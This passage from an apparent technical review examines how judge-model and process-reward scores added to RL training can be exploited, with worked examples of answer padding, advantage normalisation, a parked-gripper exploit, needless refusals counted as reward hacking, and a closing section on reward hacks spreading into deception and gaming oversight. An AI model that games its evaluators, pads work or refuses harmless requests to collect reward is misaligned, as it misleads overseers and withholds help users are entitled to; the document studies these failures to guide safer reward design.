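| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.7% | 72.1% | 66.4% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | 48.4% | 53.6% | 43.0% | 46.1% |

The potentials improved results in all six comparisons, by an average of 5.08 percentage points. The gain was almost the same in both simulations, although the judge placed 87% of runs correctly in ALFWorld and only 70% in ScienceWorld.

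The judge's knowledge may not account for the whole gain. The ladders contain information from an expert run of each task, which the outcome-only agents never received. Training with ladders also gives each step its own advantage, while outcome-only training gives the whole attempt a single one. A control with separate step returns but no potentials would have shown the effect of this change alone. Zhao and colleagues report only the averages of the three runs, so it is hard to tell how much of a three-point gain could be due to chance.

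### What a setting of ρ below 1 gives up

The reward for each step in the World Potential Model has the potential-based form, r + γΦ(x') − Φ(x), where x is everything the agent has seen and done so far. When the program adds up these rewards, however, it discounts them by β = γρ instead of γ. The researchers set γ to 0.99 and ρ to 0.95, which makes β about 0.94. With H steps left in the episode, the return from step t is

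G = discounted outcome reward − Φ(x_t) + γ(1 − ρ) × [Φ(x_{t+1}) + βΦ(x_{t+2}) + … + β^(H−2) Φ(x_{T−1})] + γβ^(H−1) Φ(x_T)

When ρ = 1, the factor in front of the square bracket is 0, and the potentials between the current step and the last one cancel, as the policy-invariance theorem requires. When ρ is below 1, these potentials stay in the return and bring back the semantic trap, because the agent earns reward for spending time at a high level of progress.

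A fork in a 30-step task shows what can go wrong. The left route takes the agent to a progress of 0.8 at once, and there it stays stuck until time runs out. The right route shows no progress until the last step, which completes the task with a probability of 30%. Success is worth 10, as in the experiments. The outcome reward alone clearly favours the right route, because the left one never succeeds. Following the researchers' rule that a failed run keeps its last potential and a successful one ends at 1, the expected returns at the fork are:

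| Setting | Left route, stuck at 0.8 | Right route, 30% success |
|---|---|---|
| ρ = 1 | 0.59 | 2.46 |
| ρ = 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.56 |

Lowering ρ reverses the choice, partly because heavier discounting shrinks a reward of 10 at the last step to 1.7 at the fork, and partly because the agent receives rewards for staying at 0.8. Real tasks rarely offer such a stark choice, and success rose in the experiments, but the guarantee no longer holds. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their objective as intentionally sensitive to how progress unfolds.

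They had a good reason to give up the guarantee. Potential-based rewards guide an agent only until it learns that the gains will cancel, and training that sums the rewards from each step onward cancels them from the start. If ρ = 1 and the final potential is zero, the judge contributes only −Φ(x_t) to a step's return, whichever action the agent takes. A step judge can therefore steer the agent in this kind of training only if its scores don't fully cancel when summed.

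*Dense Process Supervision for Search Agents via Fact Utility Estimation* credits each step with the change in potential at that step and ignores later changes, as the World Potential Model would at ρ = 0.

### When the weight cancels out

With GRPO, giving a distrusted judge's scores a very small weight can completely fail to limit their influence. If all four attempts in a group fail and the judge scores them 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, a weight λ of 0.1 gives rewards of 0.03, 0.01, 0.01 and 0.01. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives advantages of 1.73, −0.58, −0.58 and −0.58, the same as in the group where one attempt solved the problem. A weight of 0.001 would give the same result, because λ multiplies both the differences between the rewards and the standard deviation that divides them.

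Wang (2026) traced a series of training collapses to this effect in *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel*. The agents were Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained mostly in ALFWorld. At every step, the agent predicted some features of its next observation, such as its location, and a program checked the prediction. The added reward was λ times the change in accuracy since the previous step. It could total at most 0.1 per episode, compared with 10 for completing the task.

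Every run that kept this reward under ordinary GRPO failed to learn the task. In ALFWorld, the agents learned to predict almost perfectly but completed almost no tasks. Final success was 1%, 0% and 1% with λ at 0.01, 0.03 and 0.1. When Wang removed only the division by the standard deviation, success returned to the level of agents without the added reward.

These experiments did not use a judge model, and the prediction reward had little to do with the task. The World Potential Model also divides by the standard deviation, yet its agents improved, probably because its potentials measure progress on the task, so even an enlarged signal pushes in a useful direction. Dividing by the standard deviation also enlarges a judge's mistakes. A false positive that would be negligible beside a real success becomes the main training signal in a group with no successes, and such groups are most common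 early in training and on hard tasks.

*Mosaic* (2026), a method for agents that work over several sessions, adds two gates to limit the damage:

- **All attempts failed:** the program discards positive step signals and keeps negative ones.
- **The step signal conflicts with the outcome:** the signal may shrink an advantage but may not reverse its sign.

The first gate prevents the judge from reinforcing a failure. It also removes the judge's reward from groups where the outcome reward provides no learning signal, and that missing signal was the reason to add a second reward.

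### How padding earns more than a right answer

The simplest way to use a process reward model is to add its scores for all the steps to the outcome reward. The discount factor γ is usually 1, so later steps count in full. If the scores are positive, every extra step increases the total reward, even if it contributes nothing to the solution.

Suppose a correct solution has five steps that score 0.8 each. A wrong solution also has five steps, but the judge detects an error in the last one and scores it 0.1. A third solution contains the same error and then restates the problem ten different ways, and the judge rates each restatement as reasonable, with a score of 0.6. A correct answer earns an outcome reward of 1. The table shows the totals under four ways of combining the step scores.

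| Solution | Sum | Lowest score | Average | Sum of logarithms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, five steps | 5.0 | 1.8 | 1.8 | −0.12 |
| Wrong, five steps | 3.3 | 0.1 | 0.66 | −3.20 |
| Wrong, with ten restatements | 9.3 | 0.1 | 0.62 | −8.30 |

The judge made no serious mistake here, since it caught the error and a restatement of the problem is reasonable. But the sum still gives the padded wrong answer almost twice as much reward as the correct one. If the step scores are multiplied by 0.1, the wrong answer needs more padding, but 18 restatements are enough for it to overtake the correct one. A padded correct answer would receive even more reward, but a model can learn to pad much more easily than it can learn mathematics.

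Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025), in *Linking Process to Outcome*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on maths problems with two existing kinds of process reward model and no outcome reward. The reward rose quickly while accuracy on test problems fell. The answers grew longer, and a measure of repetition that runs from 0 to 1 came close to its maximum. An outcome reward might have slowed this decline, but the results show that process reward models can give high rewards to long, repetitive answers.

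### Scoring the chance that the reasoning is still sound

The remedy that Zhang and colleagues propose, conditional reward modelling, changes what the judge estimates. For each step t, the judge gives h(t), the probability that the reasoning goes wrong at that step if everything before it was right. The probability that the reasoning is still sound after t steps is then

S(t) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(t))

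The researchers use the logarithm of S(t) as a potential. With γ = 1, the reward for a step is the change in this potential, which simplifies to log(1 − h(t)). A probability is never above 1, so the reward is never above 0. It is 0 for a flawless step and negative for a doubtful one, which is why the restatements lower the total in the last column of the table.

The judge was trained on solutions labelled with the first wrong step and whether the final answer was correct. The same maths model was then trained with different rewards and tested on six problem sets.

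| Reward during training | Average accuracy on the six sets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary process reward model | 36.9% |
| Conditional reward model | 48.5% |
| Outcome reward | 43.7% |
| Outcome reward and conditional reward model | 49.7% |

In the last two rows, the most important comparison for an added reward, the judge raises the average by 6 points. However, some of the test sets are small. The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, has 30 questions, and the judge alone reached 43.3% on it while the judge and the outcome reward together reached 33.3%, a difference of three questions.

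Zhang and colleagues cite the guarantee of potential-based shaping, but it does not apply to their method because the last potential is log S(T), the log of the judge's score for the finished solution, instead of zero. That score therefore stays in the total reward. Suppose the judge gives a wrong but fluent solution a 90% chance of being right, and a correct but unusual one a 20% chance. The wrong solution gets log 0.9 = −0.11. The correct one gets log 0.2 = −1.61 plus an outcome reward of 1, for a lower total of −0.61. Setting the last potential to zero would restore the guarantee when there is an outcome reward. Without one, the leftover potential has to stay because it is all the model learns from.

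### Counting only the worst step

In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) kept an ordinary process reward model but changed how its step scores are combined. Process reward models had already proved useful for picking the best of many finished answers. For that task, people usually judge an answer by its lowest-scoring step, because one false step makes a proof invalid. Training on the sum of the scores therefore optimises something different from what the scores are good at measuring.

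In their min-form method, the return from any step up to the worst one is the score of that worst step, and the return from later steps is zero. A small change to the scores achieves this without altering the training code:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × e^(−rᵢ/T) / (e^(−r₁/T) + … + e^(−rₙ/T))

The fraction gives each step's score a weight, with the largest weight on the lowest score. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step keeps its full score and all others drop to zero, so the ordinary sum of the weighted scores approaches the minimum score.

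In one of the researchers' training examples, three steps plan an approach and six carry it out, with an error midway. Under the sum, the first planning step had an advantage of 2.54 even though the final answer was wrong, while the solution steps had negative advantages. Training on many such examples taught the model to plan without ever solving anything. Under the minimum, all nine steps had small negative advantages, with the largest penalty, −0.32, at the first wrong step.

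Training collapsed almost from the start when the step scores were summed. With their minimum instead, training on step scores alone matched training on outcome rewards in 30% as many training steps. The best model based on Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on step scores supplemented with 10% outcome rewards, and it averaged 53.3% on five sets of problems.

Using the minimum step score removes the reward for padding but encourages shorter answers, since a solution with fewer steps has fewer chances of a low score. Cheng and colleagues saw models reduce their answers to one step or none, and had to adjust the baseline they compare attempts against. They also found that the checking program used for the outcome reward accepted some long, highly repetitive answers as correct. These false positives could make training collapse within five updates.

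### Mixing the signals before comparing them

Even a sensible step score can outweigh the outcome if the program adds the two before comparing attempts. Suppose only the first of four attempts is correct, so the outcome rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, and the step scores total 2, 6, 2 and 2. The combined rewards are 3, 6, 2 and 2, with a mean of 3.25. The correct attempt is below the mean and has an advantage of −0.15, so training makes the only right answer less likely. OpenAI suspects that new reward terms similarly weakened an existing signal in its GPT-4o update.

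Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) call this *channel contamination* in *Process Advantage Signal Shaping*. It can also involve a third signal, a reward for following the required format. Their method, PASS, computes a separate advantage for each signal within the group and then combines the advantages. In the example, the correct attempt has an outcome advantage of 1.73 and a step advantage of −0.58. With half weight on the step scores, its combined advantage is 1.44, compared with 0.29 for the attempt with the high step scores.

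PASS addresses two more problems. The judge may score pieces of text that are shorter or longer than the model's actual decisions, so PASS groups neighbouring pieces with similar scores and gives every piece in a group the same credit. It also replaces the sum of later scores with an average, because a sum encourages padding when scores are mostly positive and giving up early when they are mostly negative. PASS reports higher accuracy than ordinary GRPO on mathematics and on questions that require combining several facts.

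An average protects against padding only if the padding scores lower than the real work. In the earlier table, ten restatements at 0.6 reduced the wrong solution's average from 0.66 to 0.62. At 0.9 each, they would have raised it to 0.82. The planning steps that misled the model in *Stop Summation* were high-scoring text of this sort. Separate advantages also do not fix the earlier problem of failed groups when the program divides by the standard deviation, because the step signal then has the same size whether or not any attempt succeeded.

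### Step scores that cancel over the whole answer

Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2026), in *Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models*, returned to the stricter aim of leaving the best answers unchanged. They adapted two methods from research on novelty bonuses. The simpler one, GRM, subtracts the average step score of an attempt from each of its step scores:

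F'_t = F_t − average of F over the attempt

The corrected scores of any attempt add up to zero, whatever its length. In the padding example, all three solutions therefore keep only their outcome reward, which is 1 for the correct one and 0 for the two wrong ones. The other method, ADOPS, changes scores only where they would disturb the order of correct answers above wrong ones. It lowers the total of a wrong answer that would match or beat the best correct one, and raises the totals of correct answers that fall behind.

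To find out how often uncorrected scores cause trouble, Forbes and colleagues examined about 84,000 stored answers to 5,750 questions. Each line of reasoning was labeled 1 for good or −1 for poor. They added each answer's labels to its outcome reward, then looked for the answer with the highest total for each question.

| Step scores | Wrong answers with the highest total | Correct answers below the highest total |
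|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 3.2% | 44.8% |
| Delta, an earlier correction | 13.5% | 0.6% |
| GRM | 0% | 0% |
| ADOPS | 0% | 0% |

The percentages are shares of all the stored answers, of which 52.2% were correct. Most correct answers therefore earned less reward than some other answer to the same question. That other answer was often correct too and just had more lines labeled as good, so this is not always harmful. But it favors longer answers, and the 3.2% are cases in which a wrong answer earned the most.

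The zeros for GRM and ADOPS follow from how the methods work, so the test confirms the mathematics but shows little about learning. Forbes and colleagues did not train a model with the corrected scores. In ordinary GRPO, where each attempt receives one advantage based on its total, GRM's step scores have no effect because they add up to zero. The corrected scores can make a difference only in a version that credits steps separately, where the guidance and the guarantee again conflict.

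### Rewarding evidence in answers about images

Some developers reward an answer for citing evidence, in the hope that a model which looks more carefully will reason better. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, tested this with Qwen3-VL models that answer questions about images. In their main task, the model had to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. They compared three rewards:

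1. **Outcome only:** the reward depends mainly on whether the model answered or refused, given a label for how risky the question was.
2. **Reference answer added:** the model also earns points for using words that appear in a reference answer.
3. **Image evidence added:** the model earns further points for words from a list of things visible in the image, and loses points for words found in neither the list nor the reference answer.

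A much larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B, then counted the answers that showed reward hacking, such as needless refusals or generic replies. The table gives the percentages for clear-cut questions.

| Model size (parameters) | Outcome only | Reference answer added | Image evidence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% | 27.7% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% | 20.0% |
| 8 billion | 19.1% | 14.5% | 17.2% |
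| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% | 14.1% |

The first reward deliberately weighted wrong decisions on risky questions twice as heavily as those on harmless ones. A model that could not tell the two apart therefore scored better by refusing whenever the chance that a question was risky exceeded one in three. Adding the reference answer removed much of this incentive.

Adding the evidence check made results slightly worse at every model size. The check counts words, so a model can satisfy it by naming objects. The lists had 19 entries on average, and an answer that mentions ten of them earns about 0.54 points whether or not they are relevant to the question. An accurate answer in the model's own words can lose points, because those words may appear in neither list. The test had only 320 questions, so each increase amounts to between 7 and 11 answers. Any one increase could be chance, but there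 was one at all four sizes. When Yao and colleagues included questions on the border between harmless and risky, the gap for the smallest model widened, with rates of 36.7% with the evidence check and 30.6% without it.

In a second task, on reading charts, Yao and colleagues replaced the word count with a vision-language model that judged whether the image supported the answer. The rate of reward hacking fell from 10.0% to 8.5%. They conclude that added evidence helps only if it can be checked reliably. This is plausible, but the experiment does not isolate the effect of reliability, because the word count and the judge were used on different tasks. The judge was Qwen3-VL-235B, the only model named as an evaluator in the paper, so the chart models may partly have learned to produce answers that this model accepts.

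## Whether the benefit carries over to new tasks and settings

The claim that a judge model generalises can mean three things. The judge may stay accurate on tasks, robots and camera positions that were not in its training data. It may stay accurate in the unusual situations an agent reaches when the judge's scores are part of its reward. Or the agent's policy may still work in new settings after training, when the judge is no longer used. Any of these can be true without the others. For example, an agent can exploit a judge that rates unfamiliar recordings well, and even an agent trained with a flawless judge can fail when someone moves the objects in the room.

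### Rating unfamiliar robots and tasks

Most shared recordings of robots show successful demonstrations, which makes it hard to train or test a judge on failures. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) turned successes into failures in two ways. They kept a video but changed its instruction, so that a robot putting a pepper in a pot counts as failing to "clean the pot on the stove". They also cut videos short before the robot had finished. They then added recordings from RoboArena, a project in which people compare robot policies and rate how far each attempt got.

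Lee and colleagues' test set has 2,831 examples from 14 types of robot, and a person checked every one. A model watches a video, reads the instruction and rates the final state from 1 (nothing relevant has changed) to 5 (the robot has met every requirement). They tested 22 models, including two they had trained to give these ratings, using other tasks. The table shows the average error in points for seven of the models. The overall figure weights each collection of recordings equally.

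| Model | All collections | RoboArena | Other collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 0.67 | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.83 |
| Qwen3-VL, 8 billion parameters | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 1.61 | 1.44 | 1.61 |

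If the five ratings were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have an average error of 1.2. Most of the models did better than that, but not by much. These models are from 2025, and later ones may err less, but the newer models in the test were not always better. GPT-5.2 had an error of 0.89, higher than GPT-5's.

The averages also hide large differences between robots and scenes. GPT-5 was off by 0.28 points on one collection from Austin and by 1.37 on one from Tokyo. Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest error of all the models on a collection from Berkeley, 0.40 compared with 1.17 for GPT-5, but was off by 1.49 on recordings of robots that move objects without gripping them. The RoboReward judge came first overall but had an error of 1.39 on a two-armed robot. The overall ranking is therefore little help in choosing a judge for a particular robot, and anyone doing so would have to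 test the candidates on that robot.

The ranking may be biased because Lee and colleagues used GPT-5 mini to filter the examples they had generated, and the people who made the final check could see its reasoning. This may have favoured GPT-5 mini, which finished ahead of the larger GPT-5, and the two RoboReward judges, whose training labels went through the same filter. Training Qwen3-VL to become the larger RoboReward judge reduced its error by 0.23 points on the collections with generated failures but only by 0.08 on RoboArena, where the failures were real. Part of the improvement may therefore come from familiarity with how the examples were made.

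Generated failures still helped. Lee and colleagues trained a version of their smaller judge without them, so all its examples of failure came from RoboArena, which uses a single type of robot. Its error on RoboArena was 0.80, about the same as with generated failures. Across all the collections, however, its error was 1.45 instead of 0.85, a difference that testing only on RoboArena would have missed.

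### From accurate ratings to better policies

Lee and colleagues also checked whether a judge's accuracy on recordings predicts how well a robot learns from its scores. They took judges at different stages of training, measured each one's errors on new recordings of three simulated tasks, and trained robots with its scores. The correlation between accuracy and the robots' final performance was 0.83.

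They then trained a physical robot arm on two tasks that were not in the judge's training data. The only reward was a single score from the judge at the end of each attempt. The table shows success rates across 20 attempts.

| Source of the reward | Moving a toy monkey onto a towel | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
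| A person | 75% | 90% |

Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google DeepMind trained for robotics, made some basic errors. It gave 5 out of 5 to an attempt in which the gripper slid off to one side and the drawer stayed shut, and 2 out of 5 to one in which the drawer opened. When asked to describe the failed attempt, it wrote that the gripper's fingers closed around the handle and the arm pulled. Lee and colleagues suggest that the model fills in a typical sequence of events from partial evidence. If so, it will tend to overrate attempts that begin in the usual way, which a half-trained robot often produces.

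The RoboReward judge did not repeat this success everywhere. In Wu and colleagues' *Large Reward Models*, it made a simulated robot perform slightly worse than before, and Gumbsch and colleagues got no meaningful success with it on their simulated tasks. One likely reason for Wu and colleagues' result is that the judge had learned to rate complete attempts, but they asked it for a score every ten steps. A judge's benefit may therefore not carry over when it is used in a new way, even if the robot and task are familiar.

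Wu and colleagues' modest gain came in a simulator that was not a source of their judges' training data, though two other simulators were. The gains were larger on two types of physical robot, where the progress judge selected attempts for imitation. Success rose from 38% to 57% for putting a toy giraffe in a bowl, from 43% to 55% for stacking a can on a cube, from 47% to 62% for opening a drawer, and from 8% to 88% for pulling a tissue out of its box. The smallest of these gains is seven more successes in 60 attempts, which could be chance. The original Qwen3-VL, whose results were mixed, did even better on the tissue task, at 95%, so the special training mainly made the results more consistent.

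Both sets of experiments replaced the environment reward with the judge's score, so they don't show whether adding the score to that reward would help on new tasks.

### From opening a drawer to closing one

In *Rewarding DINO*, Krack, Jülg and colleagues (2026) tested a smaller change, from a task to its opposite. Their judge is also much smaller. A pretrained network with 21 million parameters encodes images from two cameras, another pretrained network encodes the instruction, and a small network trained by the researchers turns both encodings into a score. The training data came from 24 simulated tasks, many of them in opposite pairs such as opening and closing a door, so that the judge could not ignore the instruction. It learned to rank pairs of states in the same order as the simulator's own reward. The recordings included robots acting at random as well as experts, because an agent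 that starts from scratch spends its early training in states that no expert visits.

Krack and colleagues left closing a drawer out of the judge's training, although the judge had learned to score opening one. The table compares the judge's results on the tasks it was trained on with its results on closing a drawer.

| Measure | Familiar tasks | Closing a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs of states ordered correctly | 93% | 51% |
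| Rank correlation, all runs | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Rank correlation, expert runs only | 0.94 | 0.72 |

An accuracy of 51% is about what guessing would give. The researchers attribute the drop to the simulator's reward for this task, which is mostly either zero or one. When a robot moves at random, the true reward hardly ever changes, but the judge's score fluctuates. This explains the lower rank correlation better than it explains the accuracy, because the accuracy test left out pairs with nearly equal rewards. Many of the remaining pairs presumably compared a closed drawer with an open one, which should have been easy for a judge that interpreted the instruction correctly.

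The result for expert runs is more encouraging. In a plot of one such run, the judge's score started fairly high, fell as the arm moved away from the drawer, and peaked when the robot closed the drawer. An agent rewarded with that score at every step could get stuck before the dip.

This judge's accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points when Krack and colleagues paraphrased the instructions, probably because the training data already contained several wordings for each task. Larger models are not necessarily this stable. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that vision-language reward models can give conflicting rewards to the same recording when the instruction is paraphrased.

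Unlike the other two studies, *Rewarding DINO* adds the judge's score to an environment reward, in potential-based form. On eight simulated tasks, the environment reward only marked success. Agents could solve some tasks, such as closing a window, with that reward alone, but they solved most only with the judge's score or the simulator's detailed reward. However, all eight tasks were in the judge's training data. The researchers did not train an agent to close the drawer using a judge trained only on opening drawers, which would have tested whether shaping still helps on a task that is new to the judge. They also trained the judge on a simulated copy of a real scene and used it to score recordings of a physical robot picking up a cube, but they had no true reward to compare the scores with.

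### How a small error becomes a large loss

As with the falls from the ledge in Montezuma's Revenge, a judge's accuracy can drop as the agent's behaviour changes, even if the judge stays the same. Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, derive a bound that makes this precise. They had language models in mind, but the argument works for any learned score between 0 and 1:

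average error on the agent's behaviour ≤ C × √(mean squared error on the training data)

The *coverage coefficient* C measures how far the agent has moved from the judge's training data. It is the root mean square, over the data, of the ratio between how often the agent does something and how often it occurs in the data. C is 1 if the agent's behaviour matches the data exactly, and it grows as the agent concentrates on behaviour that is rare in the data.

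Suppose a judge scores a robot's attempts to open a drawer correctly, except that it gives a 1 instead of a 0 when the robot parks its gripper in front of the handle. The robot does this in one of every 1,000 training recordings, so the judge's mean squared error is 0.001 and the square root of that is 0.032. The table shows what happens as the robot parks its gripper there more often.

| Share of attempts that end with the gripper parked | C | Limit given by the bound | Actual average error |
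|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1%, as in the training data | 1.0 | 0.03 | 0.001 |
| 10% | 3.3 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 50% | 15.8 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 31.6 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The judge is correct on 99.9% of its training data in every row. If parking takes fewer steps than opening the drawer, an agent that discounts later rewards and trains on the judge's score alone does best by always parking and never opening the drawer, which is the worst possible result. A more accurate judge would not necessarily help, because any error rate above zero can include a rare behaviour that the judge wrongly rewards. If parking occurred in only one recording in a million, the error on the data would be far smaller, but the agent would still do best by parking.

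If the recordings contain no parking, the judge's error on them is zero, but C is infinite and the bound guarantees nothing. An engineer would need to know the judge's error on the behaviour the agent will eventually learn, but the agent has not yet learned that behaviour when the engineer tests the judge.

Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of two factors, one for the change in tasks and one for the change in the agent's behaviour. If new tasks contribute a factor of 3 and the agent's learning contributes a factor of 4, the limit on the error can be 12 times as high as on the training data. A judge that is somewhat inaccurate on unfamiliar tasks may therefore be much less accurate when it scores an agent that is learning on them.

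With an environment reward and sensible weights, opening the drawer becomes the best policy again, but the agent can learn this only after opening it once. If the judge's reward is potential-based, the judge's error can slow learning but cannot change which policy is best, no matter how large C becomes.

### High test accuracy and failed policies

The parked gripper is invented, but Tien, He and colleagues (2022) measured the same effect in three simulated tasks in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. They fitted reward networks to more than 52,000 comparisons between pairs of attempts. The labels came from each task's true reward, so they contained no human mistakes, and the networks received all the information they needed to work out that reward. The researchers then trained robots on the learned rewards and compared them with robots trained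 on the true ones.

| Task | Accuracy of the learned reward on new pairs | Success with the learned reward | Success with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding a person with a spoon | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratching an itch on a person's arm | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

In all three tasks, the learned reward was higher for the failing policy than for the successful one, so the failures came from the reward and not from poor training. In the reaching task, the reward favored folding the arm and spinning very fast.

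The feeding task shows how such an error gets into a reward. In nearly all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front, so its distance to the mouth and its position along the approach line rose and fell together. The network relied on position, so the reward is higher for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head than for feeding them. The test set was unlikely to reveal this error because almost every pair compared spilled food with a successful feed, and the network still ranked those correctly.

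These were small networks with no pretraining, and their inputs were measurements such as joint angles instead of images. A foundation model was trained on enough pictures of people eating that it is unlikely to make this mistake. It can still rely on features that usually accompany success, as LIV did when it rewarded an arm for being in the position it would reach after opening a door.

Tien and colleagues also found that accuracy on held-out comparisons predicted a policy's performance poorly, and performance sometimes fell as accuracy rose. This seems to contradict the correlation of 0.83 in *RoboReward*. Much of the difference is probably due to how far the agents could stray. Lee and colleagues fine-tuned a policy that already imitated successful demonstrations, so the robot's behaviour probably stayed close to the recordings. They also compared judges of very different quality, including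 one with no special training. Accuracy may help tell good judges from bad ones but be of little use for predicting which of two good judges has a weakness the agent will find.

Wu and colleagues found that two of the three judges they tested became more accurate as the agent learned, even though the judges themselves were kept fixed. They tested the judges on 80 simulated attempts from before and after reinforcement learning. The progress judge ordered 80.1% of pairs correctly before and 93.4% after. The judge of task completion improved from 45.4% to 63.9%, while the judge that picks the better of two frames stayed at about 85%. The researchers attribute the gains to the trained policy reaching successful states more often. The judges had learned mainly from successful videos, so reinforcement learning moved the robot's behaviour closer to their training data.

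This result is encouraging, but the training was short and raised the success rate by only a few points, so the policy may not have trained long enough to exploit the judge's weaknesses. The average can also improve while the remaining failures become harder to recognise. For example, a robot may fail early in training by never getting near the drawer, and later by stopping a centimetre short. *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (2026) examines how learning changes the states that vision-language models have to judge when they monitor whether a robot has succeeded.

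Developers can keep C small in two direct ways. One is to penalise the agent for moving away from a reference policy, which is standard when training language models on human preferences. This penalty suits an agent that starts from a good policy, but an agent that starts from random behaviour has to move a long way to learn anything. The other way is to keep labelling what the agent currently does, as RL-VLM-F does, so that the judge's training data continue to match the agent's behaviour.

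### Learning the wrong goal from the right reward

An agent no longer receives rewards once training ends, so removing the foundation model that supplied them does not immediately change its behavior. How well the agent does in a new setting depends on which of many possible behaviors it learned during training.

*Goal misgeneralisation* occurs when an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a video game in which the player gets past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. The game generates a new level each time, but in training the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers placed the coin at random, the agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, mostly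 ignoring the coin.

Unlike in reward hacking, the agents here scored poorly on the reward they had trained on, which was correct throughout. On the training levels, running to the right also got them the coin, so they could not have learned from any amount of practice there which of the two the designers meant.

Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn a substitute goal when it is simpler than the real one or provides more frequent feedback. A second experiment illustrates the effect of more frequent feedback. Agents received a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training, there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test, there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

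Varying the training levels is an effective remedy. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of the level could find coins anywhere. The amount of variety needed depends on the task. When Langosco and colleagues trained agents to find cheese near the corner of a maze, the agents kept heading for the corner until the region where the cheese could appear was quite large.

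### How an added reward could cause or cure this

The CoinRun experiments did not use a judge model, but adding one could make the problem worse. Suppose a designer adds a progress judge trained on recordings of good play. Players in those recordings move steadily to the right, so the judge gives higher scores the further right the agent gets. The coin provides a reward only once per level, while the judge provides one at almost every step, so the agent gets frequent feedback for moving right, the substitute goal it was already inclined to learn.

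Potential-based shaping does not prevent this, because its guarantee covers only the environment where the agent trains. On levels with the coin at the end, looking for the coin and running to the right can both be best policies. The guarantee does not determine which one the agent will learn, and a potential that rises towards the right could make it more likely to learn to run right. The agent would still reach a perfect score in training, and sooner than without the judge, so its learning curve would not show the problem.

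A judge that recognises the coin may not help either. If it scores the distance to the coin, its scores on the training levels are almost the same as if it scored the distance to the right-hand end, so an agent can't learn the difference from those levels.

A good judge could help where the environment reward is missing or very rare. If the designers have varied levels but cannot detect success on them, a judge that recognises the coin in the image could supply the reward. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent came to pursue the coin after it continued learning on the test levels without any reward there. The agent used a different method, ACE, but the result suggests that experience of the new levels is valuable even without the environment reward. A judge might also help an agent learn more from a small share of varied levels, by guiding it to coins that it would rarely reach by chance.

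In both cases, the judge must not share the agent's confusion. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) uses the term reward confusion for cases where a learned reward depends on features that merely coincided with success in its training data, as the feeding robot's reward did. A pretrained judge has the advantage of having learned about coins from data outside the game, and in that data they could have been on the left, on the right or in someone's hand. Additional training on expert runs of the same game could weaken that advantage.

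### Reward hacks that spread to other behaviour

A language model that learns to exploit a faulty judge during training might also exploit other evaluators in new settings. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue that a model can learn a general strategy from particular hacks. In their account, the model comes to treat whatever evaluates it as separate from the task, with weaknesses of its own, and can then look for such weaknesses elsewhere. They cite evidence that seemingly harmless shortcuts can develop into deception and attempts to game oversight, and that such behaviour can survive later safety training.

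If this is right, removing a process reward model at the end of training would not undo the harm. A model that had learned to pad its answers because a judge scored long solutions higher might also try to cheat on unit tests. The concern applies mainly to language models, which can represent the idea of being evaluated. The NetHack agent that hallucinated to pass the oracle task relied on one monster and one faulty check, and nothing suggests that it would have tried anything similar in another game.

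The survey's argument applies to any imperfect evaluator, including human ratings and automatic checks. It does not specifically address judge scores added to a trustworthy outcome reward, where hacking could spread either more or less. With the outcome reward included, some hacks no longer raise the total reward, so the model has less opportunity to practise them. But combining the rewards also gives the model two evaluators to learn about, and one may be easier to satisfy.

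### Comparing shaped and unshaped agents in new settings

To find out whether the benefit of an added reward carries over, researchers need to train some agents with it and some without, then test both in new settings. Experiments with language models come closest to this because they routinely test on new problems. The World Potential Model and the conditional reward model, for example, both improved results on problems held out from training, but these were similar in kind to the training problems. Such tests show that the agents had not simply memorised answers, but they don't show what happens when a cue that was reliable in training stops working.

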